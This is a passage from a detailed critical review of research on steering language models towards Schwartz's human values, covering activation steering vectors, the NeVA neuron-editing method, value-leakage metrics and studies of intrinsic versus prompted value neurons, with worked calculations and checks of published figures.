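| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| *From differences in activations* | | | | | |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
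| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *Trained to change the output* | | | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The first four methods use the positions of the two kinds of answer in the model's internal state. CAA averages the differences between them, and SAS does the same after converting the stream into a larger set of sparse features. SphericalSteer rotates the stream without changing its length, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path. BiPO and OPT train a vector to make the wanted answer more likely, while COLD-Steer estimates how one training step would shift the stream. These last three methods can use any direction that changes the answer, and the circle is almost absent from their vectors. ConVA was not among the seven, but its probe also learns from differences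 in activations.

The correlations are moderate, and even the strongest, 0.51, leaves most of the variation among pairs unexplained. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for it, but that calculation assumes the 190 pairs are independent. They all come from the same 20 vectors, so the true p-value is higher.

Some of the agreement may also come from the data. The 9,324 arguments produced about 25,500 samples, so a typical argument serves as an example for two or three values. If annotators often gave neighbouring values to the same argument, the vectors for those values would be similar for that reason alone. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama, though about half the samples in that test still came from arguments with several labels. The difference between the two families of methods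 remained in this test, and also when the researchers drew a new sample or paraphrased all the texts.

Larger models followed the circle more closely. With CAA, the correlation rose steadily from 0.25 in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 in the one with 9 billion, and from 0.13 in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion to 0.41 in the one with 12 billion. Instruction tuning weakened the correlation for every method. This matters for practical steering because the models people talk to are instruction-tuned, as are the models edited in most studies of values.

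### What a push towards one value does to the rest

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. They subtracted the average effect of each steered value and the average change in each tested value, then checked whether the remaining effect shrank with distance around the circle. It tended to do so for the four methods based on activations, with a rank correlation between closeness and effect of 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. For the other three methods, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama.

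They conclude that vectors which respect the circle lift compatible values and suppress opposing ones. But because the average change is subtracted, the result shows only that opposing values gain less than neighbouring ones, not that they fall. If steering towards security raised the other values by 5 points on average but self-direction by only 2, self-direction would score −3 even though it rose.

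The subtracted average could be large in this dataset. In most samples, the answer that expresses the value is a human-written argument for a proposal, and the neutral answer is a machine-written objection to it. Every vector may therefore push the model towards supporting proposals, or towards human-sounding prose, which would raise accuracy on all 20 values. Subtracting the average removes that shared component from the analysis but leaves it in the vector that steers the model. The uncentred cosines that Jin and colleagues report are therefore the better guide to side effects for someone who wants to change only one value. Subtracting the shared component before steering might reduce those side effects, but neither team reports trying it.

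Even without that component, a vector that follows Schwartz's theory would also shift neighbouring values, as with achievement and power. However, the theory may not accurately predict the side effects in a given model. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) finds that the causal links between values inside language models differ considerably from those in humans, and uses the model's own links to choose interventions with fewer unexpected effects.

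In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) found that when they steered with more than two value vectors at once, each tended to have less effect and the text was more likely to become incoherent. They were trying to match answers to individual users, so they took 152 value profiles from a survey of Americans and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give advice on dilemmas. For each dilemma, a classifier picked out the relevant values, and the system steered towards the two that mattered most to the user. If no values were relevant, it applied no steering.

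Steering raised the average rank correlation between the user's priorities and those in the answer from 0.13 to 0.34. A prompt that named the same two values, along with relevant ones to play down, raised it to 0.37. Combining steering with that prompt raised it to 0.48 but lowered the average rating for logical quality from 4.0 to 3.2 out of 5. Users who put power or achievement first got the worst match; ConVA also had difficulty with power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults work against these values. They also warn that the vectors for two conflicting values may partly cancel when added.

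## Editing value neurons to limit effects on other values

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues released NeVA, a method that edits only a few neurons per layer. It is meant to steer a model towards one value with fewer side effects on the others. Their study is the most direct comparison of neuron editing, steering vectors and fine-tuning as ways to steer values. Most of the tests use Llama 3 8B Instruct, and some also cover Llama 2 13B Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

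### Choosing neurons by what they write

NeVA starts from ConVA's matched texts, 100 pairs for each value. Yang and colleagues train a linear probe at each layer on 70% of the pairs and test it on the rest. Each probe takes the residual stream at the last token of a text as its input. The researchers keep a probe only if it classifies more than 95% of the held-out texts correctly, which allows at most two mistakes in 60 texts.

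Each neuron then gets a score, the cosine between its output vector and the probe's weight vector w:

sᵢ = (oᵢ · w) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

A neuron counts as aligned if its score is positive, which means that a positive activation moves the stream towards the value, and as opposed if its score is negative. NeVA selects the neurons with the largest scores in either direction, usually the top 3% of each layer.

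It does this only in the middle layers, because probes were inaccurate in the early layers and interventions in the last layers made the text less fluent. In Llama 3 8B, these are layers 11 to 26. Three percent of the 14,336 neurons in each layer is about 430. Across 16 layers, that makes about 6,900 neurons, or 1.5% of those in the model. The total is smaller if some layers have no probe that passes the accuracy check. ValueLocate selected about 1,800 neurons in a model of the same size, and the personality method edited about 43,000.

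Unlike those two methods, NeVA doesn't need to record when neurons are active. Once the probes exist, it selects neurons by computing one cosine for each. But the top 3% always contains 430 neurons, however weak their alignment. The residual stream in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 above or below zero. About 3% of random vectors would have a cosine above 0.034 or below −0.034. Being selected is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has anything to do with the value.

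The probes can also carry over flaws from their training texts. The security direction promotes tokens such as "safeguard" and "crime", but also "Installing", which had already appeared in ConVA's security direction. The benevolence direction promotes tokens including "kindness" and "Volunteers", along with fragments of computer code.

### An edit that always pushes the same way

While the model runs, NeVA changes the activation of each selected neuron:

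mᵢ′ = mᵢ × (1 + sign(mᵢ) × sign(sᵢ) × β)

The strength β is usually 0.9. The table works through the four possible cases.

| Neuron | Activation | Calculation | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2 | 2 × (1 + 0.9) | 3.8 | +1.8 |
| Aligned | −0.2 | −0.2 × (1 − 0.9) | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Opposed | 2 | 2 × (1 − 0.9) | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Opposed | −0.2 | −0.2 × (1 + 0.9) | −0.38 | −0.18 |

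An aligned neuron's activation always goes up and an opposed neuron's always goes down. The rule thus handles the negative activations of gated layers, which the personality method and probably ValueLocate ignore. Since m × sign(m) is just |m|, it has a simpler form:

mᵢ′ = mᵢ + β × |mᵢ| × sign(sᵢ)

The edit therefore adds β|mᵢ| sign(sᵢ)oᵢ to the stream for each selected neuron. Along the probe direction, this moves the stream by

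β × |mᵢ| × ‖oᵢ‖ × |sᵢ|

which is never negative. Every edit pushes towards the value, and the push is larger where the neuron is more active. Yang and colleagues describe their probes as measurement tools and not as intervention vectors. In effect, though, NeVA adds a steering vector along the probe direction, assembled from a limited set of output vectors and scaled by context. It is the same rule that Yang, Sondej and colleagues used against toxicity, with the sign reversed. They changed 55% of all neurons by 1% each, and NeVA changes 1.5% of them by 90%.

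The assembled vector could point in nearly the same direction as the dense one it is meant to improve on. Suppose each of 430 neurons adds a vector of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.1 with w. The parts along w add up to 43. If the remaining parts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, leaving a sum with a length of about 21. The total would then have a cosine of 0.9 with w, compared with 0.1 for each neuron. In a real layer, a few very active neurons may dominate the sum and pull it away from w. Yang and colleagues do not report this cosine, so it is unclear how far NeVA and ConVA differ in direction and how far only in strength. Unlike NeVA, ConVA also stops steering once the probe's output reaches its target.

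### Control of the target value

The main test uses ConVA's 100 open-ended questions per value, and GPT-4.1-mini judges the answers. Yang and colleagues report that in Llama 3 8B, NeVA had the highest control success rate on all ten values, with at least 97% of its answers fluent. The gains were largest for benevolence, universalism and self-direction. CAA improved control more consistently than ConVA or fine-tuning did, but its answers became less fluent on several values. NeVA also improved control significantly in the other two models.

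Exact figures are available for achievement in Llama 3 8B, where the researchers varied the share of neurons and the strength of the edit.

| Method | Neurons edited per layer | Strength β | Control success rate | Fluency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 6% | 100% |
| ConVA | – | – | 28% | 100% |
| NeVA | 1% | 0.9 | 33% | 100% |
| NeVA | 2% | 0.9 | 47% | 98% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.9 | 52% | 98% |
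| NeVA | 4% | 0.9 | 63% | 98% |
| NeVA | 5% | 0.9 | 64% | 93% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.6 | 36% | 100% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.7 | 47% | 99% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.8 | 49% | 97% |
| NeVA | 3% | 1.0 | 61% | 98% |

NeVA beat ConVA at every setting in the table. At a strength of 0.5, which the table leaves out, its rate was 26%, slightly below ConVA's. Control improved with more edited neurons and with stronger edits, and fluency fell clearly only when 5% of neurons were edited. The researchers chose 3% as a compromise across the ten values. It doesn't mark a natural boundary between neurons that matter for achievement and neurons that don't, since moving to 4% raised control by another 11 points without reducing fluency.

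In the random-neuron control, the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons left scores close to those of the unedited model, so an arbitrary edit of this size is not enough to change them. The rewritten rule also predicts this result, because random neurons have smaller cosines with w and the same β therefore produces a much smaller push along the value direction. A stricter control would edit more random neurons, or edit them more strongly, until the push along w equaled that of NeVA's edit. If control success then matched NeVA's, the direction would explain the effect and the choice of neurons would matter only for efficiency.

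### How the judge treats balanced answers

Balanced answers count as failures, as in the ConVA study, so the unedited model's 6% for achievement does not mean that it rejects achievement in the other 94%. The judge's instructions tell it to answer "No" if there is any sign that the model means to weigh pros and cons, even when the part of the answer it can see lists only pros. (The answers are cut off at a length limit.)

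One published example asks whether Ava should go to a celebrity chef's cooking class or a community workshop. When ConVA steers the model towards hedonism, the answer describes the class as exciting but leaves the choice to Ava's "personal interests and priorities". With NeVA, the answer recommends the class because treating oneself is important, which clearly expresses hedonism more strongly. But the score can't distinguish a method that has no effect from one that shifts the model partway while the answer stays balanced, so it favours methods that make the model take sides.

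This rule probably lowers the fine-tuned model's scores the most. Yang and colleagues trained that model on the FULCRA dataset, not on ConVA's matched texts. In two of the three published examples, its answer starts with a disclaimer that, as an AI language model, it has no personal opinions or cannot decide for people, and then lists factors to consider. If this pattern came from FULCRA, the low scores reflect the choice of data more than a limit of fine-tuning.

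ConVA may not have performed at its best either. Yang and colleagues adjusted CAA's strength for each model but used the same ten target probabilities for ConVA in all three. For conformity and security, these probabilities are nearly identical to those Jin and colleagues chose for Llama 2 7B Chat. In the original study, ConVA outperformed every alternative in Llama 3 8B, including CAA. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the same model and questions, CAA gave more consistent improvements than ConVA. NeVA's lead over ConVA on achievement is large, but better settings for ConVA could reduce it.

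### Measuring value leakage

Yang and colleagues call an unintended rise in a value that nobody targeted value leakage. (*Value Leakage* (2026) uses the term for something else, the influence of a model's own values on its answers.) To measure it, they steer the model towards value i and give it the questions for another value j. The leakage is the rise in j's control success rate over the unedited model, and a fall counts as zero:

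leak(i → j) = max(rate of j when steering towards i − rate of j in the unedited model, 0)

They then divide by the gain that the same method achieves when it targets j directly:

leakage ratio = leak(i → j) / gain(j)

A ratio of 0.5 means that steering towards i raises j half as much as steering towards j does. The paper's formula divides by the gain of the steered value i, but its description refers to the evaluated value j. The published results match the description. In ConVA's matrix, every ratio for leakage into hedonism is a multiple of one sixth after rounding (0.17, 0.50, 0.67 and so on up to 2.50). This would be expected if all nine ratios had the same denominator, which must then be the gain for hedonism.

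Across all 90 pairs of values in Llama 3 8B, the reported average ratio is 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA, a reduction of about 40%. In the printed matrices, NeVA's 90 entries average 0.40, as reported, but ConVA's average 0.58, which would make the reduction 31%. ConVA's matrix also has many repeated entries. The ratio for stimulation is exactly 0.75 when steering towards seven different values, and four entries for universalism are exactly 0.82. Independent tests with 100 questions each would rarely produce so many identical ratios, and the paper doesn't explain them.

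The larger difficulty is that the ratio divides by the effect on the targeted value, so a method with a strong effect on its targets can have a lower ratio while causing more leakage. Suppose one method raises a value by 20 points when it targets it and by 13 points as a side effect, for a ratio of 0.65. Another method raises the value by 40 points as a target and by 16 points as a side effect, so its ratio is only 0.40 although it leaks more.

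The result was similar for achievement, the only value with published gains for both methods. ConVA raised it by 22 points and NeVA by 46. Multiplying these gains by the ratios gives the leakage into achievement in percentage points.

| Leakage into achievement | ConVA | NeVA |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio over the nine other values | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Average rise in the control success rate | 8 points | 12 points |
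| Largest rise (when steering towards security) | 24 points | 37 points |

By the ratio, NeVA leaks less into achievement, but the actual rise in achievement was about half as large again.

Small gains in a few values also account for most of the difference between the averages. ConVA's ratios for hedonism, conformity and tradition are so large because it had little effect on these values. The entries are consistent with gains of only 6, 4 and 10 points, and dividing a rise of 13 points by a gain of 4 gives a ratio of 3.25. Over the other seven values, the average ratio is 0.36 for ConVA and 0.38 for NeVA.

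Yang and colleagues write that NeVA isolates values better than ConVA at comparable strength on the target, but NeVA controlled the target more strongly in their comparison. A fairer test would weaken NeVA until it controlled the target only as well as ConVA, then compare the leakage in percentage points. For achievement, a β of 0.5 would weaken NeVA enough.

### What the leakage may consist of

Because the judge rejects balanced answers, leakage can rise without any change in the model's priorities. Suppose steering towards security makes the model take sides on an additional 40% of the achievement questions, and it picks the achievement option in half of those. Achievement's rate then rises by 20 points, even though the model does not prefer achievement to the alternatives.

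The judge's prompt may have added to the count. In the published example for achievement, the judge has to decide whether the answer favours the high-achievement choice "or reflects a strong preference for security", a phrase that looks left over from an earlier prompt for security. If the researchers used this wording throughout the achievement test, an answer that favoured security could have counted as favouring achievement. In both matrices, steering towards security does raise achievement more than steering towards any other value.

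Falls in other values do not affect the measure. Under NeVA, steering towards power has a ratio of zero for all nine other values, which means that each either stayed level or fell, but the ratio does not show which. The difference matters to anyone using the method, who may want to increase a model's emphasis on power without reducing its emphasis on benevolence. Schwartz's circle predicts falls in opposing values, and Abootorabi and colleagues count them in a steering method's favour.

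Steering in the opposite direction shows how uneven the side effects can be. When NeVA targeted achievement, power rose 1.24 times as much as when NeVA targeted power itself. Some rise is expected because the two values are neighbours on the circle, but the circle represents their relationship as symmetrical.

### Leakage within and between groups

Yang and colleagues also examine where the leakage comes from. Leakage within one of Schwartz's four higher-order groups is easier to accept than leakage between groups. For each group, the researchers add up the leakage into its values and compute the share that comes from steering towards other values in the same group. They report shares of 21 to 34% for ConVA and 57 to 63% for NeVA, and conclude that NeVA mostly confines leakage to related values.

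The detailed matrices provide a check on the published group shares, because a group's share must lie between the lowest and highest shares among its members, whatever their gains. For example, 22% of the leakage into universalism under NeVA comes from steering towards benevolence, and 20% of the leakage into benevolence comes from steering towards universalism. The share for self-transcendence, which consists of these two values, should therefore be between 20% and 22%, but the published figure is 61%. The table gives the same comparison for every group, with hedonism counted under openness to change.

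| Group receiving the leakage | ConVA, published | ConVA, from the detailed matrix | NeVA, published | NeVA, from the detailed matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 34% | 28–39% | 63% | 28–43% |
| Self-enhancement | 21% | 0–5% | 57% | 0–38% |
| Self-transcendence | 28% | 19–24% | 61% | 20–22% |
| Conservation | 24% | 0–60% | 57% | 39–60% |

Only NeVA's figure for conservation is consistent with the detailed matrix. Counting each value's own gain in its group's total would not explain the discrepancy either, since it would bring self-transcendence to at most 37%. The ranges for the two methods overlap in every group, so the claim that NeVA keeps leakage within related values lacks support until someone reconciles the two sets of figures. Some of NeVA's largest individual ratios are between values in different groups. Steering towards security raises benevolence by 1.23 times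 benevolence's own gain, and steering towards self-direction raises it by 1.14 times.

The researchers measured leakage only in Llama 3 8B and only for NeVA and ConVA. They did not measure it for fine-tuning or for CAA, the more consistent steering method in the control test. The data therefore can't show whether neuron editing leaks less than fine-tuning.

### Subtracting the side effects from a dense vector

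Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, try to limit side effects while still using dense vectors. They steer Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on questions about the climate towards one of four themes: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Each vector is a CAA-style difference between the model's internal state with and without a persona that stresses the theme. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, such vectors had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another, so steering towards one theme also pushes the model strongly towards the others.

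The correction uses the matrix G of all these cosines. If p lists the pushes the experimenter wants along each direction, the method adds the vectors with coefficients

c = G⁻¹p

If two unit-length directions A and B have a cosine of 0.8, adding A alone moves the stream by 1 along A and by 0.8 along B. The formula gives 2.78 × A − 2.22 × B as the edit that moves the stream by 1 along A and not at all along B. The movement along A is 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1, and the movement along B is 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0. The cancellation is exact in the stream, but later layers are non-linear and may bring the side effects back.

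Pan and colleagues have a judge model compare a steered answer with an unsteered one and pick the one that emphasizes a theme more. A theme's score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks the steered answer, so 50% means no change. The net effect is the target theme's score minus the average score of the other three themes.

| | Target theme | Other themes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
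| Uncorrected vectors | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected vectors | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, mainly by making the other themes less prominent than in the unsteered model. Such falls raise this score, whereas Yang and colleagues leave them out of theirs. Neither measure suits someone who wants to change one value without changing the others, because for them a fall is as much a side effect as a rise. Reporting the size and direction of the change in each value would serve this purpose as well as those of the two measures.

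The corrected vectors had a weaker effect in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the net effect rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points. Simply instructing the smaller model to emphasise the theme gave a net effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the effect of corrected steering.

Pan and colleagues also trained probes to detect the themes, and the probe directions were almost perpendicular to the CAA-style ones, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. They argue that the directions that detect a value are not those that steer it. This would be a serious problem for NeVA if it carried over, because NeVA ranks neurons by a probe direction. It may not carry over, because their probes detect whether a question involves a theme, while NeVA's separate texts that uphold a value from texts that reject it, which is closer to what steering has to change. In Pan and colleagues' own test, the probe vectors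 also steered about as well as the uncorrected CAA-style ones, with 55.5% on the target theme.

### Effects on general ability

Yang and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy while steering the models towards each of the ten values and averaged the results. The last column gives the mean change from the unedited models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
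| No intervention | 65.7% | 49.2% | 72.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 63.0% | 47.2% | 70.2% | −2.4 points |
| CAA | 65.0% | 49.9% | 65.7% | −2.3 points |
| ConVA | 64.1% | 49.9% | 72.3% | −0.4 points |
| NeVA | 64.1% | 49.1% | 72.8% | −0.5 points |

NeVA's clear advantage is over fine-tuning, which lost 2.0 to 2.7 points in every model. On Llama 3 8B, the model used for most of the other results, NeVA tied with ConVA and did slightly worse than CAA. In Qwen, CAA lost 6.9 points and fine-tuning only 2.4, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement that fine-tuning consistently caused the largest loss. Changes of a few tenths of a point, such as NeVA's gain in Qwen, are too small to interpret.

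The best evidence for NeVA is that it achieved stronger control than ConVA for about the same loss of MMLU accuracy. ConVA's low losses are surprising, though, because Yang and colleagues removed its gate, and Jin and colleagues had found that without the gate MMLU accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The model and the choice of subjects may explain part of the difference. Weaker steering would also explain it, and would fit ConVA's low control success rate in this study. If so, the MMLU comparison is between a strong neuron edit and a mild dense one, and the similar losses count in NeVA's favour.

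The published table reports only average scores over ten values, which could hide a large loss for one of them. NeVA has also not been tested on written mathematics problems, where Zheng and colleagues found that personality edits caused large losses.

### Costs and stated limits

Training a probe takes up to 20 minutes per value on a single GPU, and fine-tuning for one value takes up to six hours on a more powerful GPU. NeVA takes about five seconds to process a batch of 50 prompts. ConVA takes up to five seconds for a single prompt, and Yang and colleagues say it is hard to batch because each prompt needs its own steering strength. That may be a limit of the software more than of the method, since the strength comes from one dot product per token, which a GPU can compute for many prompts at once.

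Yang and colleagues tested NeVA on one value at a time. They expect that combining edits for several values could make the model unstable when the values conflict, a problem that Poole and Jahanbakhsh had when they combined more than two dense vectors. They also expect any method to leave some leakage between neighbouring values, because Schwartz's theory treats these values as related. All their tests used single questions, so it is not known whether an edited model keeps expressing the intended value over a long conversation.

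## What value neurons respond to, and how far they explain the model

One argument for editing neurons is that people can inspect them one at a time, which is impossible with the thousands of coordinates of a steering vector. Han and colleagues describe value neurons as finer-grained, interpretable components of a value vector. Their *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, first released in September 2025, examines vectors and neurons in the same models to test whether a value that a model expresses on its own depends on the same parts of the model as a value it is prompted to hold. The answer matters for methods such as ValueLocate, which finds neurons through role-play.

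### Two vectors for each value

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages that touch on Schwartz's values from real conversations between people and chatbots. The model answered each message twice. The first time, its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) was empty, so any value in the answer came from training. The second time, the system prompt contained an instruction to prioritise a particular value. The researchers varied this instruction, using five templates and 100 wordings of the definition for each.

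GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value. It agreed with human annotators in 91.5% of judgements on a sample of 300 answers. Han and colleagues took the difference in average residual stream between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not. This gave them a trained-in vector, which they call "intrinsic", and a prompted vector.

The two sets of answers respond to different questions, unlike ConVA's matched pairs, so the vectors may reflect topics that often occur with a value as well as the value itself.

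The researchers also tried the weights of linear probes as steering vectors. The probes identified value expression very accurately (F1 of about 0.95) but steered less well. At the same multiplier, the probe raised scores on a values questionnaire by 1.72 points in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.41 for the trained-in vector. NeVA ranks neurons by a probe direction, so this result is a reason to test it with averaged differences instead.

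### Removing one vector from the other

The trained-in vector v_T and the prompted vector v_P for a value have a positive cosine at every layer. To isolate what is specific to the trained-in vector, Han and colleagues subtract its projection onto the prompted one:

v_T-only = v_T − [(v_T · v_P) / (v_P · v_P)] × v_P

The remainder is perpendicular to v_P. Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives the prompted-only part.

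If v_T = (4, 3) and v_P = (5, 0), their dot product is 20 and each vector's dot product with itself is 25, so the formula subtracts 0.8 × (5, 0) = (4, 0) from v_T and leaves (0, 3). With the vectors swapped, it subtracts 0.8 × (4, 3) = (3.2, 2.4) from v_P and leaves (1.8, −2.4).

The original vectors have a cosine of 0.8, and the remainders have a cosine of −0.8. The cosine of the two remainders is always the negative of the cosine of the originals. The more two vectors have in common, the more directly their remainders oppose each other, so the remainders should not be treated as two independent mechanisms.

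Han and colleagues' lists of the words each vector promotes and suppresses fit this geometry. For conformity, the prompted-only vector strongly promotes "conformity", "harmony" and "conform", and the trained-in-only vector strongly suppresses the same three words.

### Sorting neurons by angle

To search for neurons in each layer, the researchers project every neuron's output vector onto the plane that contains v_T and v_P. They keep the neurons with the longest projections, for example the top 15%. In Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 2,800 of the 18,944 neurons in a layer.

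They then use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to draw two perpendicular axes in the plane. One, the shared axis, runs between v_T and v_P. The other separates them and has a trained-in end and a prompted end. A neuron counts as shared if its projection lies within 30° of the shared axis, trained-in-only if it lies within 30° of the trained-in end, and prompted-only if it lies within 30° of the prompted end.

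In the example, the shared axis points along (3, 1) and the trained-in end along (−1, 3). A neuron whose projection is (1, 1) is 27° from the shared axis, so it counts as shared. One at (0, 1) is 18° from the trained-in end, so it counts as trained-in-only. One at (1, 2) is 45° from both and belongs to no group.

If the output vectors pointed in random directions, this rule would still put about a sixth of the selected neurons in each of the three groups, because each group covers 60° of the circle.

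The rule also depends on the sign of a neuron's output vector, which is arbitrary in gated models, including all those in the study. A gated neuron's activation contains the factor uᵢ · x, so reversing the sign of both uᵢ and the output vector leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged for every input. But the reversal would turn a trained-in-only neuron into a prompted-only one and remove a shared neuron from the shared group. To know which way a neuron pushes the model, an experimenter also needs the usual sign of its activation. If a shared neuron's activation is mostly negative, amplifying it pushes the model away from the value.

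### How strongly each part steers

The main test is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which the model rates, on a 6-point scale, how similar it is to a described person. Without editing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averages about 2.9. The table shows the gain in score, averaged over the ten values. The last column comes from a version with open-ended answers, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10.

| Intervention in Qwen2.5-7B | English | Average of five languages | Open-ended, English |
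|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in vector | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 |
| Prompted vector | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 |
| Trained-in vector, common part removed | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 |
| Prompted vector, common part removed | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |
| Shared neurons | +1.28 | +1.44 | – |
| Trained-in-only neurons | +0.03 | +0.39 | – |
| Prompted-only neurons | +0.66 | +0.86 | – |

With the loss on MMLU limited to 5 points, the multiplier was 4 for the vectors and 7 for the neurons. Within that limit, both full vectors steered better than any group of neurons. The researchers also used this questionnaire to choose strengths and layers, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

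Removing the part common to both vectors nearly eliminated the trained-in vector's effect on the English questionnaire but left more than half of the prompted vector's effect. Han and colleagues infer that prompted vectors carry extra information. On the open-ended test, this asymmetry appeared in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, with the vectors at a multiplier of 2, the prompted-only part raised the score by 0.22 and the trained-in-only part lowered it by 0.06. In Qwen, the two parts had almost the same effect.

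The prompted-only part is similar for all ten values, and Han and colleagues find that it makes the model more likely to follow instructions in general. Some of the effect of neurons found by role-play could therefore come from this general tendency rather than from the value in the prompt.

Shared neurons were also the most effective group in Llama 3.1 8B, where they raised the English score by 1.07, compared with 0.43 for trained-in-only neurons and 0.59 for prompted-only ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three groups raised the English score by similar amounts, 0.34 to 0.39, but all three lowered the average score across the five languages. The sorting rule doesn't make the groups equal in size, so a larger group could have a larger effect even if its individual neurons were no more important.

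The vectors also worked in four more models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On average across the five languages, the trained-in vectors raised scores by 0.66 to 1.12 and the prompted vectors by 0.87 to 1.81. The published neuron results cover only the three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Variety of wording

Steering with the trained-in vector produced more varied text than steering with the prompted vector. In answers to dilemmas, 36.2% of two-word sequences were distinct with the trained-in vector and 34.2% with the prompted one. Removing the part the two vectors share widened the gap, to 40.2% and 20.3%. When the target value was achievement, text steered with the prompted vector often used "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while text steered with the trained-in vector often used "work", "project" and "high". In their slides for the machine-learning conference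 ICML 2026, Han and colleagues associate trained-in values with lexical diversity and natural responses, and prompted values with instruction-following and high steerability.

The wording of the prompts seems to explain much of the gap. Han and colleagues also built vectors from prompts that describe behaviour without naming the value, such as a tendency to seek out difficult tasks. On a length-adjusted measure of variety, the trained-in vector scored 0.422, the original prompted vector 0.322 and the new one 0.400. The new prompts therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap, though the researchers call this a slight recovery. The new vector still concentrated on a narrow vocabulary, much like the original prompted vector, so keywords in the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

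The difference also does not hold for neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying prompted-only neurons produced text in which 44.0% of two-word sequences were distinct, slightly more than the 42.6% for trained-in-only neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two groups were equal.

### The circle of values

Han and colleagues also checked whether the shared axes of the ten values are arranged like Schwartz's circle. In a two-dimensional projection from layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, which captures 72.5% of the variation, related values cluster in roughly the expected places. They then rotated and scaled the axes to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible and scored the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect.

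| Model | Four groups, shared axes | Four groups, random directions | Ten values, shared axes | Ten values, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

The fit of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four higher-order groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only four points to fit, even random directions score above 0.5. For the ten separate values, the shared axes clearly beat random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B, though in all three models they beat axes with shuffled labels, which scored about 0.17. The axes therefore reflect some of the order of the values, as Abootorabi and colleagues also found with steering vectors, but the circular pattern is faint outside Qwen2.5-7B.

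### What automated explanations say

To learn what individual neurons respond to, Han and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts of web text, each 64 tokens long, through each model and recorded the ten that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then read those ten excerpts and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. The table summarises the descriptions of the leading shared neurons for seven values in Qwen2.5-7B.

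| Value | What the three leading shared neurons respond to |
|---|---|
| Tradition | Spiritual and religious ideas; religious communities; veterans and experienced team members |
| Hedonism | Food preparation; groups acting together; physical sensations |
| Benevolence | Opinions and feelings; ideals such as dignity and justice; immunology and cell biology |
| Security | Names of organisations and researchers; other proper nouns; things that overflow, overcook or shatter |
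| Achievement | Proper nouns and technical terms; place names; numbers and legal codes |
| Conformity | Safety, approval and consent; intervals such as "daily" or "monthly"; criticism and displeasure |
| Power | The same three neurons as for conformity |

Han and colleagues call the shared neurons in this model highly interpretable and say they reliably encode the central features of each value, though they acknowledge that a smaller number respond to seemingly random contexts. The neuron descriptions support their claim for tradition and partly for hedonism, but none of the three achievement neurons has an evident connection with success. The paper's discussion cites 13 neurons as examples of clear meanings, but 12 of them are missing from its table of leading neurons.

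The overlap between conformity and power is a practical problem because conformity means restraining oneself to avoid upsetting others, while power means controlling them. Multiplying the three shared neurons by 7 is the same edit for either value, so any difference in the result must come from the other neurons in the set.

Some prompted-only neurons in Qwen2.5-7B clearly match the value they are listed under. One under security responds to danger and threats, and one under stimulation responds to adventure. In Llama 3.1 8B, many prompted-only neurons respond to common words such as "the" and "of". That model's leading shared neurons for achievement respond to common function words, a video-game character called Scorpion, and proper nouns and acronyms. Its neurons for universalism are a better match, and their descriptions mention social justice, climate change and shared human suffering.

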